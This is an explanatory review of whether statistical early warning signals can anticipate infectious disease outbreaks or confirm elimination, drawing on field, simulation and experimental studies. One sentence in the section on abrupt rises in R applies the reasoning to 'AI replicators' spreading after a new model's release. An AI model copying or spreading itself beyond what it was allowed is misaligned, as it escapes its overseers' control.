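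To find the weights, they simulated 10,000 records of a disease resembling mumps, each with ten years of weekly reports. R0 rose to 1 in half of the records and fluctuated below 1 with no overall trend in the other half. Population size, import rate and reporting probability varied between records. They then chose the weights that best separated the two groups, and set the alarm at the level with the lowest combined rate of false alarms and misses. When calculating the indicators, they gave each report half the weight of one three years newer.

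The classifier relied most on skewness, kurtosis and the coefficient of variation, even though the last two were the worst indicators on their own. None of the three changes if every count doubles, so the method works equally well in large and small populations. Even on simulated data, its best average AUC in cross-validation was only 0.68, a figure that includes weeks long before the threshold as well as weeks close to it.

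England began vaccinating infants against mumps in 1988, and cases fell quickly. Large outbreaks followed in 2004–2005, mainly among people of university age. When Brett and Rohani applied the classifier to national laboratory-confirmed cases, D passed the alarm level around 2000, about four years before the outbreaks.

Brett and Rohani also applied the alarm to 157 local authorities. Before 2000, an average of 4.6 authorities were above the alarm level each week. By the start of 2004, 23 were. Most of those above that level shortly before 2004 later had a large outbreak (more than 92 cases), and alarms were much rarer in places that later had small outbreaks. The alarm also tended to come earlier in places with larger outbreaks. They suggest that these places had more susceptible people, so imported cases provided evidence of conditions there more often.

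The local comparison is the best evidence so far that these signals can work on a real disease. It still has weaknesses:

- *The date.* The four years run from the alarm to the outbreak. Nobody knows when R passed 1, so some of the later local alarms may have come after it.
- *Coverage.* At the start of 2004, 134 of the 157 authorities were still below the alarm level.
- *False alarms.* Brett and Rohani acknowledged that there were many before 2004, enough that health officials might start to ignore them. A higher alarm level greatly reduced the number but also shortened the warning.

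### Whooping cough in American states

Whooping cough (pertussis) became more common in many American states after the late 1970s. Brett and Rohani ran the same classifier on monthly reports from 1980 to 2000 for the 48 contiguous states and Washington, DC. They counted 37 of these 49 places as having a resurgence and the other 12 as having none.

From 1990, almost all of the 37 were above the alarm level, but so were 30% to 50% of the 12. The AUC reached 0.8 around 1992 and kept rising. The classifier also did better than the average case count alone, so it wasn't responding only to higher counts.

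Because so many places were in resurgence, about 37 alarms were right and four to six were wrong. At the same false-alarm rate, most alarms would have been false if only a few places had been at risk, as in the earlier example of 100 districts.

Brett and Rohani attribute the false alarms in Delaware and Oklahoma to isolated outbreaks in under-vaccinated communities, and suggest that Wyoming was at the start of a late resurgence. These explanations are plausible, but a health department would not have had them when the alarm went off.

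The bigger problem is that they used the same case reports to identify resurgences and to generate the alarms. They counted a place as having a resurgence if a line fitted to the logarithm of its reported cases from 1980 to 2000 rose significantly. By 1992, more than half of the evidence for that outcome was already in the data that the classifier used. The test therefore shows that the classifier can recognise a resurgence as it develops, but not that R was below 1 when the alarms began.

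Brett and Rohani also tried the classifier on diseases that insects carry, with shorter warnings:

- *Dengue in Puerto Rico.* For type 2 of the virus, an alarm came 18 months before the 2006 outbreak, but an earlier one in 1998 preceded no large outbreak. For type 3, D was above the alarm level from about 1999 to 2004, around one small outbreak. It rose again six months before a much larger outbreak in 2008.
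- *Plague in Madagascar.* In 2017, the alarm came 27 days after the first reported case and about 30 days before the main outbreak.

Researchers picked these outbreaks because they happened, so the selection problem applies in full.

### Measles in Niger, with R known

With real records, nobody knows exactly when R passed 1. Tredennick and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a measles model to weekly reports from four cities in Niger for 1995–2005, then using it to simulate new records with realistic seasons, imports and reporting errors. The model's forecasts one week ahead explained from 55% of the variation in cases in Agadez to 89% in Maradi.

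Each simulation began with few susceptible people, as after a large outbreak. Births then added more until R reached 1. Tredennick and colleagues ran 500 simulations at each of six starting levels for each city, and compared the first half of the period before R reached 1 with the second half in each simulation.

The mean, variance, index of dispersion, autocovariance and autocorrelation were all higher in the second half, often with an AUC close to 1. These indicators worked best when the outbreak had left very few susceptible people, because R then took longer to reach 1 and each half contained more data. The AUC was already low in most cities when half of the estimated susceptible population remained.

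This limits where the signals could be useful. In further simulations, outbreaks more than halved the number of susceptible people every time in Niamey, but only 26% of the time in Zinder, 21% in Maradi and 0.9% in Agadez. A warning is therefore plausible in Niamey but unlikely in Agadez.

R eventually reached 1 in every re-emergence simulation. The AUC measures how well an indicator separates early years from late ones, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for a city where R stays low. Tredennick and colleagues also set the windows using the known date of the crossing, which a health department would not have.

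### Experiments with control populations

An experiment can provide both a known date for crossing the threshold and proper controls. *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* used an experiment on water fleas and a gut parasite that spreads poorly in cold water. Kirk and colleagues had kept four populations at 10°C and warmed four others by half a degree every 15 days. Their model of the parasite predicted that R0 would pass 1 at 12°C, which the warmed tanks reached on day 60. Every three days they examined 12 animals from each tank and replaced them with others, including some from infected stock, to import the parasite at a steady rate.

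The warning signals appeared almost as often in the cold tanks as in the warmed ones. Someone who saw only the warmed tanks would probably have reported a successful warning.

However, the conditions were unfavourable for the signals. Only about 20 samples preceded the threshold, and each 15-day window held about five. Parasite spores lasted 35 days on average, so R reached 1 in less than two spore lifetimes, but the theory requires R to approach 1 slowly. The result is strong evidence against using the signals on short records, but much weaker evidence against using them for a disease with ten years of weekly reports.

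Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues reported a similar result for honey bees in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026). In their models, a colony collapses through a transcritical bifurcation, the same type as R = 1. They compared five colonies that collapsed after a mite infestation with five treated colonies that survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the collapsing colonies, as the theory predicts. But with daily temperatures, the AUC was 0.32 for variance and 0.48 for autocorrelation, no better than guessing. Average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57.

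These figures are rough because each group had only five colonies, and hive temperature is an imperfect guide to colony size. The study's simulations also suggest that the records were far too short. In the simulations, significant trends took about 1,600 days to appear and never appeared reliably within a year.

### What 37 studies add up to

In *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks*, Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues (2023) searched for every study of these signals in infectious disease up to September 2022. Of the 37 they found, 36 reported significant signs of slowing down before an outbreak began or ended. According to the main text, 20 studies used only simulated data and 17 used real data (the abstract gives 21 and 16).

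The success rate was 36 out of 37, but only one of the studies reported a false-alarm rate. Only ten reported how early the warning came, with lead times from 10 days to 68 months. The share of outbreaks preceded by a warning ranged from 3% to 100%. Delecroix and colleagues also suspect publication bias, since researchers who find no signal are less likely to publish.

Studies of real data cover nine diseases, but the evidence for most of them is thin. The evidence on mumps, plague and dengue comes only from Brett and Rohani's paper, and the evidence on malaria comes only from Kericho. About half of the studies concern COVID-19, for which R often changed within weeks. One measles study used tweets and Google searches to look for critical slowing down in public opinion about vaccines rather than in cases.

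Two studies of influenza in Japan tracked how cases in neighbouring areas rose and fell together. Their methods had an average score of about 0.9 and gave three to nine weeks' warning. But influenza returns every winter, so a useful method would have to predict outbreaks better than the time of year alone does.

In 2025, *Early warning signals of emerging infectious diseases* tested 19 indicators on a much larger collection of 184 records, with 390 outbreaks of 31 diseases. The best combinations of indicators gave an average warning of 18 to 21 days. That is long enough to prepare hospitals or bring forward a vaccination campaign, but for measles it is less than two generations of infection. A warning that late may often come after R has passed 1.

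Some newer work has been tested only in simulations. *Multivariate resilience indicators to anticipate vector-borne disease outbreaks* (Delecroix, ten Bosch and colleagues, 2025) found that combining data on birds, mosquitoes, horses and people improved warnings of simulated West Nile virus outbreaks. The study left measuring error rates and lead times on real data to later studies.

The table compares the main tests by design.

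| Test | How researchers dated the transition | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria, Kericho | By the spike in cases | Shuffled months | Signals 4 to 24 months before the spike |
| Mumps, England | By the outbreak | Areas with small outbreaks | National alarm about four years ahead, with many false alarms locally |
| Whooping cough, US | No date, only a rising trend | 12 places without the trend | Nearly all resurgences flagged, with 30% to 50% false alarms |
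| Measles, Niger | Exactly, in simulations | Earlier years of the same simulations | AUC often near 1 if R rose slowly |
| Water fleas | By a separate model of the parasite | Four unwarmed tanks | Signals almost as common without an epidemic |
| Honey bees | By whether the colony collapsed | Five surviving colonies | No better than guessing for variance and autocorrelation |

The tests on living populations with proper controls gave the worst results, but they had the shortest records. Tests with long records gave better results but lacked an independent date, adequate comparisons or both. It is therefore reasonable to think that the signals can appear before a real outbreak, but much less reasonable to think that a health department could rely on them.

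### What nobody has shown in live use

Tredennick and colleagues say the definitive test would be to record forecasts of re-emergence and check them as new data arrive. No study described here has done this for a human disease.

Reporting delays would make the method harder to use in real time than in hindsight. Brett and Rohani dated mumps cases by the week a doctor took the sample, so their data include recent cases that would not yet have been reported to a health department using the method in 2000.

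A live test would also need many districts with no outbreak. Researchers would need to see no alarms in about 30 of them to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that fewer than one in ten gives a false alarm. They would need more districts if neighbouring ones share outbreaks.

If a health department responds to an alarm with a vaccination campaign and no outbreak follows, the campaign may have prevented one or the alarm may have been false. To tell which, researchers would need a separate estimate of R at the time of the alarm, for example from a blood survey of immunity.

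## Why do warnings fail when R rises abruptly?

The theory of critical slowing down assumes that R changes slowly compared with the time case numbers take to settle. Today's cases descend from infections weeks or months ago. If R has risen a lot since then, the variance and autocorrelation mostly reflect conditions that no longer exist. This happened across Europe before the second wave of COVID-19 in 2020, when most of the usual signals fell instead of rising.

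### How slow is slow enough?

The settling time is the correlation time from earlier, 1/(γ(1 − R)). If R rises by v each week, it rises by v/(γ(1 − R)) during one settling time. Case numbers can keep up only if this rise is much smaller than the remaining distance to the threshold, 1 − R. Rearranging gives the condition

v much smaller than γ(1 − R)²

The right-hand side shrinks with the square of the distance, so any steady rise eventually becomes too fast. The table shows roughly where that happens for an infection that lasts a week.

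| Time for R to rise from 0.5 to 1 | Case numbers fall behind from about |
|---|---|
| Ten years | R = 0.97 |
| One year | R = 0.90 |
| Five weeks | R = 0.68 |

The signals have little time to develop if R rises over five weeks, whereas they can develop over most of the approach to the threshold if the rise takes ten years.

R also has to rise steadily for an analyst to predict when it will cross the threshold. Suppose R is 0.7 and has been rising by 0.1 a year. At that rate it would reach the threshold of 1 in three years, but if the rate triples, it will get there in one. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues studied this failure of extrapolation in linked systems that each have two stable states, in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025).

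### Fewer independent observations

Even when R rises slowly, critical slowing down makes the signals harder to measure. Near the threshold, this week's count is nearly the same as last week's, so it adds little new information. For estimating the mean, a record provides about one independent observation for every two settling times. The table again assumes an infection that lasts a week.

| R | Settling time | Independent observations in a year | Years needed for 50 |
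|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 weeks | 13 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 weeks | 3 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 100 weeks | 0.3 | 190 |

A year of weekly counts at R = 0.9 therefore contains 52 numbers but only about three independent observations of the mean. In the earlier example with one import a fortnight, the true mean at R = 0.9 is 5 cases, and a one-year average would typically be off by about 4. Counting daily instead of weekly would hardly help, because the extra counts would be even more alike.

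A longer window contains more independent observations, but it also mixes data from different values of R. To get 20 independent observations at R = 0.9, an analyst needs a window of nearly eight years. For R to change by no more than 0.05 in that time, a steady rise from 0.5 to 1 would have to take at least about 77 years.

That requirement applies to a single, fairly precise reading near the threshold. Detecting that an indicator has risen since R was low takes less precision, which is why simulations in which R rose over ten or twenty years could still show clear trends. Combining records from many similar places also helps, because it provides more observations without a longer window.

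### The second wave of COVID-19

In *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues tested ten indicators on daily case reports from 27 European countries. They estimated R for each country and used the reports from R's lowest point after the first wave to its peak after crossing 1. Including some data from after the crossing gave the indicators an advantage.

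In theory, nine of the ten indicators should rise as R approaches 1, all except the coefficient of variation. Across the 270 combinations of country and indicator, the indicator rose significantly in only 22 and fell significantly in 61. No country had more than three rising indicators, and in Germany one rose and six fell.

The main reason is that the first wave had not finished. Lockdowns had pushed R below 1, but a large number of infections takes time to die away. R started rising again while cases were still falling. As the average number of cases fell, so did the size of the swings around it, which hid the approach of the second wave.

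R also rose through the threshold too fast for case numbers to settle. It typically took six weeks to go from its lowest point, often around 0.77, to its peak. The settling time at R = 0.77 is about nine weeks if people incubate the virus for about five days and are then infectious for ten, as Dablander and colleagues assumed in their simulations.

They tested this explanation by simulating a population of a million with 10,000 people infected at the start. Control measures cut R from 3 to 0.5, where it stayed for 25 to 200 days before rising to 1. At R = 0.5, imported cases alone would keep about 400 people infectious, far fewer than were infected at the start. About 15% of the excess above 400 would remain after 50 days at R = 0.5, and about 0.05% after 200 days.

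- *With 200 days to settle,* every indicator except kurtosis and the coefficient of variation separated populations heading for a second wave from those that were not.
- *With 50 days or less and a fast rise in R,* autocorrelation, decay time and the index of dispersion tended to fall more before a second wave than they did without one.

The mean and variance had high AUCs even after a short pause because, although they fell in both groups of simulations, they fell less when a second wave was coming. That difference would not help a health department, which would need to know how fast cases would have fallen without a second wave. The standard test instead tests for a rise, by comparing the record with artificial records that have no trend. It detected almost none of the simulated second waves when the timing resembled Europe's.

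A falling indicator is no warning either, because the indicators also fell when no second wave followed.

### Why other COVID-19 studies found warnings

In *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues asked whether the signals work in places where the theory's assumptions roughly hold. They chose ten places with good data and grouped them by how fast R had risen and how closely the random fluctuations followed a bell curve. Six places, including Austria, Luxembourg and Singapore, came closer to meeting the assumptions than the other four, which were Denmark, Israel, Japan and Nepal.

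Variance had an AUC of about 0.7 in the six places that suited the theory and 0.2 or less in the other four, where variance tended to fall. Autocorrelation performed close to chance even in the first six. The best warning came five days ahead, in Luxembourg, which was running more than 70,000 tests a week in a population of about 600,000.

Even those five days are uncertain, because the researchers dated the transition to the first day when the estimated probability that R exceeded 1 reached its maximum. R had probably crossed 1 somewhat earlier, so the warning may have come at the crossing or after it.

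In the European study of 27 countries, one of Luxembourg's indicators rose and four fell. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Dablander and colleagues looked for a trend in new cases over 75 days, starting when R was lowest. Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues looked for short trends in the number of people currently infected, and concentrated on the last month before the transition, when less of the first wave remained.

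O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, judged the signals more favourably. They combined standard deviation, autocorrelation and skewness into one measure, and counted a warning when it stayed unusually high for two days in a row. After each wave subsided, they discarded the earlier data and restarted the analysis, which removed much of the decline that had hidden the signals in the European study.

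For Europe's second wave, this measure gave a warning in two-thirds of countries, on average 27 days ahead. In the United Kingdom, it missed the first wave, gave a warning 48 days before the second and was 10 days late for the third. Across all regions, warnings of the third wave came five days late on average. O'Brien and Clements suggest that the quiet period before the third wave was too short, lasting only one or two weeks in some countries.

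These lead times are measured back from the start of a clear rise in cases, not from when R passes 1. Cases grow slowly at first after R passes 1, so a signal can come weeks before the clear rise but still be too late to warn of the threshold. The first wave is the clearest example, because the virus arrived with R already well above 1. No threshold was approaching, so any warning could only have been an early sign of growth. O'Brien and Clements also left the trend in the data, so rising cases alone would raise the standard deviation. Their main results count missed waves but not false alarms.

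Detecting growth four weeks before it becomes obvious would be valuable, but it is not the same as predicting growth before it starts. None of these studies shows a dependable warning of COVID-19 while R was still below 1.

### Drift, steps and chance

COVID-19 falls between a slow drift and a sudden jump in R. Researchers classify abrupt changes in other systems by mechanism. *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) lists gradual loss of stability, random fluctuations, conditions that change too quickly and single large shocks. For an epidemic, three mechanisms matter most.

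| Route | Example | Trace in earlier case counts |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | Immunity falls over years as fewer children get vaccinated | Yes, if imports are frequent and the record is long |
| Step | A lockdown ends, or a more transmissible variant arrives | None, unless R pauses on the way up |
| Chance event | One traveller infects dozens of people while R stays at 0.9 | None, though such events are more common when R is near 1 |

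If R is 0.6 through Sunday and 1.3 on Monday, every count up to Sunday reflects an R of 0.6, so no statistic calculated from them can reveal the jump, however long the record is. The same would apply to AI replicators if a new model raised R on the day of its release.

A warning is still possible when R rises in small steps and pauses between them for many settling times. For example, if R rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and stays there for a year, a week-long infection has a settling time of five weeks, so the counts have time to reflect the new value before the next step.

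Abrupt rises in R often have visible causes, which partly makes up for the missing signal. A government knows when it plans to reopen schools, and laboratories can identify a new variant from its genes. In these cases, estimating how much the change will raise R is more useful than waiting for case counts to change.

Chance can produce a large outbreak without any change in R. *Modeling spillover dynamics* (2024) notes that random fluctuations can resemble new epidemic waves even below the threshold. It gives the probability of a major outbreak above the threshold as 1 − 1/Rⁿ, where n is the number of infected people who arrive together. At R = 1.1, one infected traveller has a 9% chance of starting a major outbreak, while a group of ten has a 61% chance. Earlier case counts would not show whether one infected traveller or ten are about to arrive. An analyst who knows R and the number of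 imports can estimate the probability of a large outbreak in the coming year, but not when it will happen.

### When the pathogen itself changes

Evolution can also raise R abruptly. An animal virus might infect people regularly but spread poorly between them, with an R well below 1. During one chain of transmission, a mutation might produce a strain with an R above 1.

Antia, Regoes and colleagues (2003), in *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases*, showed that a rise in R can make this much more likely even if R stays below 1. Every case is another opportunity for the virus to mutate, and chains contain more cases as R rises. If each case has a small chance μ of producing the new strain, and that strain has a reproduction number R₂, then

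chance of an epidemic per import ≈ μ × 1/(1 − R) × (1 − 1/R₂)

The middle term is the average size of a chain. The last term is the chance, in the simplest model of spread, that the new strain survives its first few generations. If one case in 10,000 produces a strain with an R₂ of 1.5, an epidemic follows from one import in 15,000 at R = 0.5, one in 3,000 at R = 0.9 and one in 300 at R = 0.99.

Some viruses may need more than one mutation to cause an epidemic. *Insights into the Evolution and Emergence of a Novel Infectious Disease* (2010) models an intermediate strain that spreads better than the original but still can't sustain itself. If a change in conditions, such as more crowding, doubles the average chain of infections for both strains, the chance of reaching the epidemic strain roughly quadruples.

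The original strain's cases contain no information about the mutant's reproduction number, R₂, because the original strain's transmission chains would look the same whether R₂ were 0.9 or 3. The warning signals can show that the virus is getting more opportunities to mutate, but not whether a dangerous mutation exists or when it will occur.

There may be no trend to detect. In *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (2009), when a chain of infections dies out, any adaptation to spreading between people is lost, and the next chain starts with the poorly adapted animal strain again. The average chain therefore stays the same from year to year until one happens to produce the epidemic strain.

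*Emergence failure of early epidemics* (Breban, 2024) also considers a long chain of mutations that don't affect how the disease spreads. A virus could accumulate these mutations while every indicator based on case counts stayed flat. Genetic sequencing might reveal them if scientists knew which mutations to look for.

The number of cases is more useful for judging this risk than for estimating R. The chance of a dangerous mutation depends on how many people catch the virus, whether from animals or from each other. Doubling the imports doubles the risk, even though it does not bring the original strain closer to the threshold.

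### Between the threshold and the first large outbreak

A signal that comes too late to anticipate the crossing can still come before a major outbreak. Dibble and colleagues worked out how long that interval lasts. They assumed that R rises from 1 by b each year and that imports arrive at rate a. In the simplest version of their model, each import starts a major outbreak with probability 1 − 1/R. The chance that none has done so t years after the crossing is

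exp(−a[t − ln(1 + bt)/b])

The table gives the median wait, calculated with this formula, until the import that starts the first major outbreak. The outbreak then takes more time to become visible.

| Imports a year | Rise in R a year | Median wait | R by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5.7 years | 1.29 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 1.6 years | 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 6 months | 1.03 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 6 months | 1.26 |

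R keeps rising during the wait for an epidemic to start, so a longer wait leads to a larger epidemic. If nobody responded, an epidemic that starts at R = 1.08 would infect about 14% of susceptible people, and one that starts at R = 1.29 would infect about 41%. In simulations by Dibble and colleagues, longer delays also led to larger outbreaks of the same disease.

Places with the longest waits for a major outbreak also have the least data. A place with one import a year, for example, has few small outbreaks from which to calculate a warning signal. Dibble and colleagues suggest that warnings are more likely where imports are frequent, because several minor outbreaks then usually precede the first major one.

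The usefulness of an alarm in this interval depends on how quickly a health department can act. In the example with 12 imports a year and R rising by 0.05 a year, suppose the alarm comes six months after R crossed 1, no major outbreak has started, and a vaccination campaign takes another six months. The department has about an 80% chance of finishing before the import that would start a major outbreak. Without the campaign, R would be 1.05 by then, so immunising about 5% of the remaining susceptible people would bring it back to 1, and immunising more would push it below 1.

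Researchers disagree about whether a signal that rises before R = 1 counts as a successful warning. *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment* treats the visible jump in cases as the event to predict, so it scores such a signal as a false alarm. Its error rates can't be compared directly with those of most other studies described here, because they would score the same signal as correct.

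Dablander and colleagues question whether R = 1 is the right trigger for action. In several European countries, R crossed 1 and then hovered there or fell again, and governments can't impose strict measures every time that happens. They suggest that estimating R directly and forecasting when it will pass 1 may cost no more than watching the indicators and be more reliable. The objection is strongest for costly measures such as lockdowns. A department that responds by vaccinating people who have missed their doses doesn't need to know whether R is 0.95 or 1.05, because the campaign is worthwhile either way.

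## Can the signals show that a disease is close to elimination?

For malaria, as for measles, *elimination* means ending the local spread that would continue even if imports stopped, as *How absolute is zero?* explains. A programme working towards elimination needs to know whether its present effort, if continued, will make the disease die out or only bring cases down to a lower level, in which case it will have to do more. Drake and Hay (2017) point out in *Monitoring the Path to the Elimination of Infectious Diseases* that a fall in cases doesn't show which of these is happening.

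While a disease is common, estimating R doesn't show whether it is close to elimination, because an established disease has an R of about 1 whatever its R0. Elimination depends on the value R would have if the disease were rare and control measures stayed in place, which must fall below 1. In the SIS model, that value is R0, calculated using β as reduced by the control measures.

### Approaching the threshold from above

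In an SIS model with N people, the average number infected is N(1 − 1/R0). The variance depends on how often random events disturb this number and how quickly it recovers. As R0 falls towards 1, there are fewer infections and recoveries to disturb it, but it also recovers more slowly. These effects almost cancel, and *The problem of detrending when analysing potential indicators of disease elimination* derives a variance that works out at N/R0 for the number infected. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

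coefficient of variation = √R0 / (√N × (R0 − 1))

The table compares a disease approaching elimination with the earlier example of an emerging disease. Infections last a week in both, and the disease approaching elimination starts in a population of 10,000.

| | Emerging, R = 0.5 | Emerging, R = 0.9 | Declining, R0 = 2 | Declining, R0 = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 5 | 5,000 | 909 |
| Variance | 2 | 50 | 5,000 | 9,091 |
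| Index of dispersion | 2 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| One-week autocorrelation | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Coefficient of variation | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.014 | 0.105 |

The index of dispersion and autocorrelation are the same at R = 0.9 and R0 = 1.1, so they measure the distance to the threshold equally well from either side. The coefficient of variation stays flat for an emerging disease but rises more than sevenfold as a disease approaches elimination. Most of that rise comes from the falling mean, since the standard deviation increases only from 71 to 95.

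Variance is a less dependable sign. Using the SIR model, O'Regan and Drake predicted that the variance in the number infected would fall before elimination, while the coefficient of variation would rise. They predicted that autocorrelation would rise too, but that it would fall again very close to the threshold when infections were imported. Variance also falls in counts of new cases, as described earlier. Southall and colleagues found that the coefficient of variation rose before elimination in both current and new cases. It almost perfectly separated declining diseases from stable ones.

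### Why elimination looked easier to predict

In O'Regan and Drake's simulations, most indicators had AUCs close to 1 for elimination, but the AUCs for emergence were barely above 0.5. They attribute the poor results for emergence partly to bifurcation delay, because they used only data from before the threshold, when cases had not yet taken off.

The two tests were also very unequal.

| | SIS, elimination | SIS, emergence | SIR, elimination | SIR, emergence |
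|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5 million | 100,000 |
| R at the start, if the disease were rare | 10 | 0.4 | 17 | 0.68 |
| Years to reach the threshold | 450 | 30 | 470 | 10 |
| Counts in each record | About 450 | About 30 | About 470 | About 120 |

No health department has 450 years of data, but O'Regan and Drake also simulated a faster SIR campaign that reached the threshold in 28 years. Autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation still did well in that simulation, although variance did not. Record length therefore can't be the whole explanation.

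Another reason is that the comparison was easy. The stable populations had no vaccination, so a high AUC shows that an indicator can distinguish a vaccination campaign from no campaign, but not that it can distinguish a campaign that will succeed from one that will fall short. O'Regan and Drake also calculated the coefficient of variation from the raw counts, so any decline within a window raised it. If cases fell evenly from 1,000 to 500 with no random variation, the coefficient would be 0.19, higher than its true value at R0 = 1.1.

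*The problem of detrending* used a harder comparison, in which some campaigns stalled at R0 = 1.3 and others continued past the threshold. Removing the trend with a moving average also removed the predicted rise in variance, and Kendall's τ for variance then did little better than guessing at telling the two groups apart. The coefficient of variation kept rising in the successful campaigns and levelled off in the stalled ones, so its τ separated them almost perfectly. But the sharp rise came somewhat after the threshold, so it is better for confirming success than for predicting it.

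Even this test was fairly easy, because a campaign stalled at R0 = 1.3 leaves 23% of people infected, and anyone watching the average would see that cases had stopped falling. A campaign stalled at 1.05 would leave about 5% infected and be much harder to tell from a successful one.

### Smallpox and the forecast of a crossing

Drake and Hay simulated smallpox in a population of 100,000. Vaccination of newborns began in year 350, and coverage rose gradually towards 96%. With their parameter values, R0 is 4, so the disease can't persist once coverage passes 75%. Coverage reached that level in year 381, but the disease remained long afterwards.

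The coefficient of variation, calculated in windows of 30 yearly counts, stayed roughly level before the campaign, rose steadily as the disease approached the threshold, fluctuated erratically after it, and fell as the last cases disappeared. The rise looked almost the same whether 95% or 5% of cases were reported.

Steady underreporting does little harm because it reduces the mean and the real swings in the same proportion. It also adds some random variation:

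observed coefficient² = true coefficient² + (1 − ρ)/(ρ × mean number of cases)

If 5% of cases are reported, the added term is 0.02 with 1,000 cases a year and 0.95 with 20. With 20 cases, the coefficient would be close to 1 even if the true number of cases never changed. Drake and Hay's result is therefore reassuring while a disease is still common, but not when only a few cases remain.

They also tried to forecast when the campaign would reach the threshold. They fitted the curve w = a/(t − c) + b to the coefficient, where t is time and c is the estimated date of crossing. Across 1,000 simulations, the estimates were early on average, with a bias of less than 1%.

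That figure makes the method look more accurate than it is. If it is a percentage of the year number, 381, it allows an error of nearly four years in a campaign that took 31 years to reach the threshold. A date that is too early is also more dangerous than one that is too late, because it could encourage a programme to stop too soon. The researchers also fitted each curve up to the point where the coefficient reached 75% of its maximum, which nobody could identify until the maximum had passed.

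### Four ways to control malaria

O'Regan and colleagues simulated malaria control in a community of 1,000 people and 10,000 mosquitoes. They ran 500 simulations of each of four interventions: reducing biting, reducing the number of mosquitoes, shortening human infections and shortening mosquitoes' lives.

The number of cases can be a poor measure of progress. In their model, R0 starts at 225 and about 99% of people are infected. Removing 90% of the mosquitoes reduces R0 to 22.5, but by the model's equations about 90% of people would still be infected in the long run. Most of the fall in cases comes near the end, so a programme could make great progress before cases fall much.

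Variance and the coefficient of variation were the best indicators overall. But variance is awkward to use because whether it rises or falls depends on the control measure. The theory predicts that it rises as mosquito numbers fall but drops as human infections get shorter. The coefficient of variation rose with all four measures. It was also the most robust when the researchers hid between 10% and 80% of cases.

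Autocorrelation did less well when control shortened infections or mosquitoes' lives. This may matter little in practice, because those simulations were unrealistic. Treatment alone had to shorten infections from 100 days to about 11 hours to reach the threshold. Killing mosquitoes sooner had to cut their lives from ten days to about an hour.

As in the 2013 study, disease control stayed constant in the comparison populations, so the test didn't include programmes that stall just above the threshold.

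### Measles in real countries

Graham, Winter and colleagues (2019) provide the best evidence from real records in *Measles and the canonical path to elimination*. They used the yearly measles cases countries had reported to the World Health Organization since 1980, and plotted each country's average incidence against the coefficient of variation over the previous ten years.

Countries tended to follow the same path, starting with many cases and little change from year to year. As vaccination rose and birth rates fell, there were fewer cases, but the number varied more from year to year. Near elimination, both incidence and variation were low. The Americas had reached almost the same point on this path in 1995 as Africa did in 2008.

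A low coefficient of variation can therefore mean either that control has barely begun or that it has nearly succeeded, and an analyst needs the average incidence to tell which. The path also helps with planning vaccination campaigns, because the people who remain susceptible tend to be older as countries move along it. Graham and colleagues estimate that campaigns for children up to age five probably miss more than half of them.

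The path roughly predicts how countries will move next. Countries moved within 45 degrees of the predicted direction 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected for a direction picked at random. Graham and colleagues built the path from some of the same records, which probably improved the match. Several countries in the Americas moved backwards along the path between 2015 and 2017. The study shows that the expected pattern occurs, but it doesn't show that the pattern reveals the threshold, because it didn't estimate when R0 under vaccination fell below 1 in any country.

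### When few cases are left

The coefficient of variation is much less useful once a disease is rare. If a country with no local transmission goes from 100 independent imported cases a year to four, the coefficient rises from 0.1 to 0.5 only because there are fewer cases. Below the threshold, as shown earlier, the coefficient depends on imports and the length of infection, so it can't show whether R is 0.9 or 0.3.

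Surveillance also tends to change near elimination. *A Research Agenda for Malaria Eradication* notes that many remaining infections cause no symptoms in places where malaria was recently common. Counting sick people therefore misses much of the transmission, so programmes have to search for infections instead. Searching can raise the number of recorded cases while the true number falls.

Better surveillance can also reduce transmission, because health workers treat the infected people they find. But *Surveillance considerations for malaria elimination* warns that control efforts may weaken as malaria becomes less common. Reporting and R can therefore change together, which makes a trend in any indicator hard to interpret.

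Even the definition of an imported case may change. As Swaziland (now Eswatini) approached malaria elimination, health workers first asked patients about travel in the previous two weeks. According to *Mapping residual transmission for malaria elimination*, they extended the period to four weeks in August 2012 and later to eight. A patient who had returned from Mozambique six weeks earlier could count as local under the first rule but imported under the last. If such a change raised the number of cases classed as imported from 60 to 70 out of 100, the estimate of R would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 with no change in transmission.

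### Just below the threshold

A disease can take a long time to die out after control brings R below 1. Without imported cases, 1,000 infections take about seven settling times to fall to one. For a week-long infection, that is 14 weeks at R = 0.5 and 69 weeks at R = 0.9. For malaria, with the recovery times given earlier, it is about four years at R = 0.5 and 21 years at R = 0.9.

If a programme stops during this period, R can rise above 1 while there are still infected people who could restart the epidemic. O'Regan and Drake therefore urge programmes to continue until the last chains of transmission have ended. Malaria cases in Sri Lanka rose from 17 in 1963 to 440,644 in 1968. Harris and colleagues cite a review that found 75 malaria resurgences worldwide between 1930 and 2000, mostly after control programmes had weakened.

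A country with no cases may still be at risk of an epidemic. The official test for measles elimination is at least 12 months without transmission under good surveillance, which authorities verify after 36 months, according to *Prediction of measles elimination in Côte d'Ivoire by 2030*. But with R at 1.1 and one imported case a year, a country would still have about a 75% chance of going three years without a major outbreak.

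Estimating R from the remaining outbreaks, as for measles, helps because this method works best where the coefficient of variation fails. It shows how much R could rise before reaching 1, which a trend in the counts does not.

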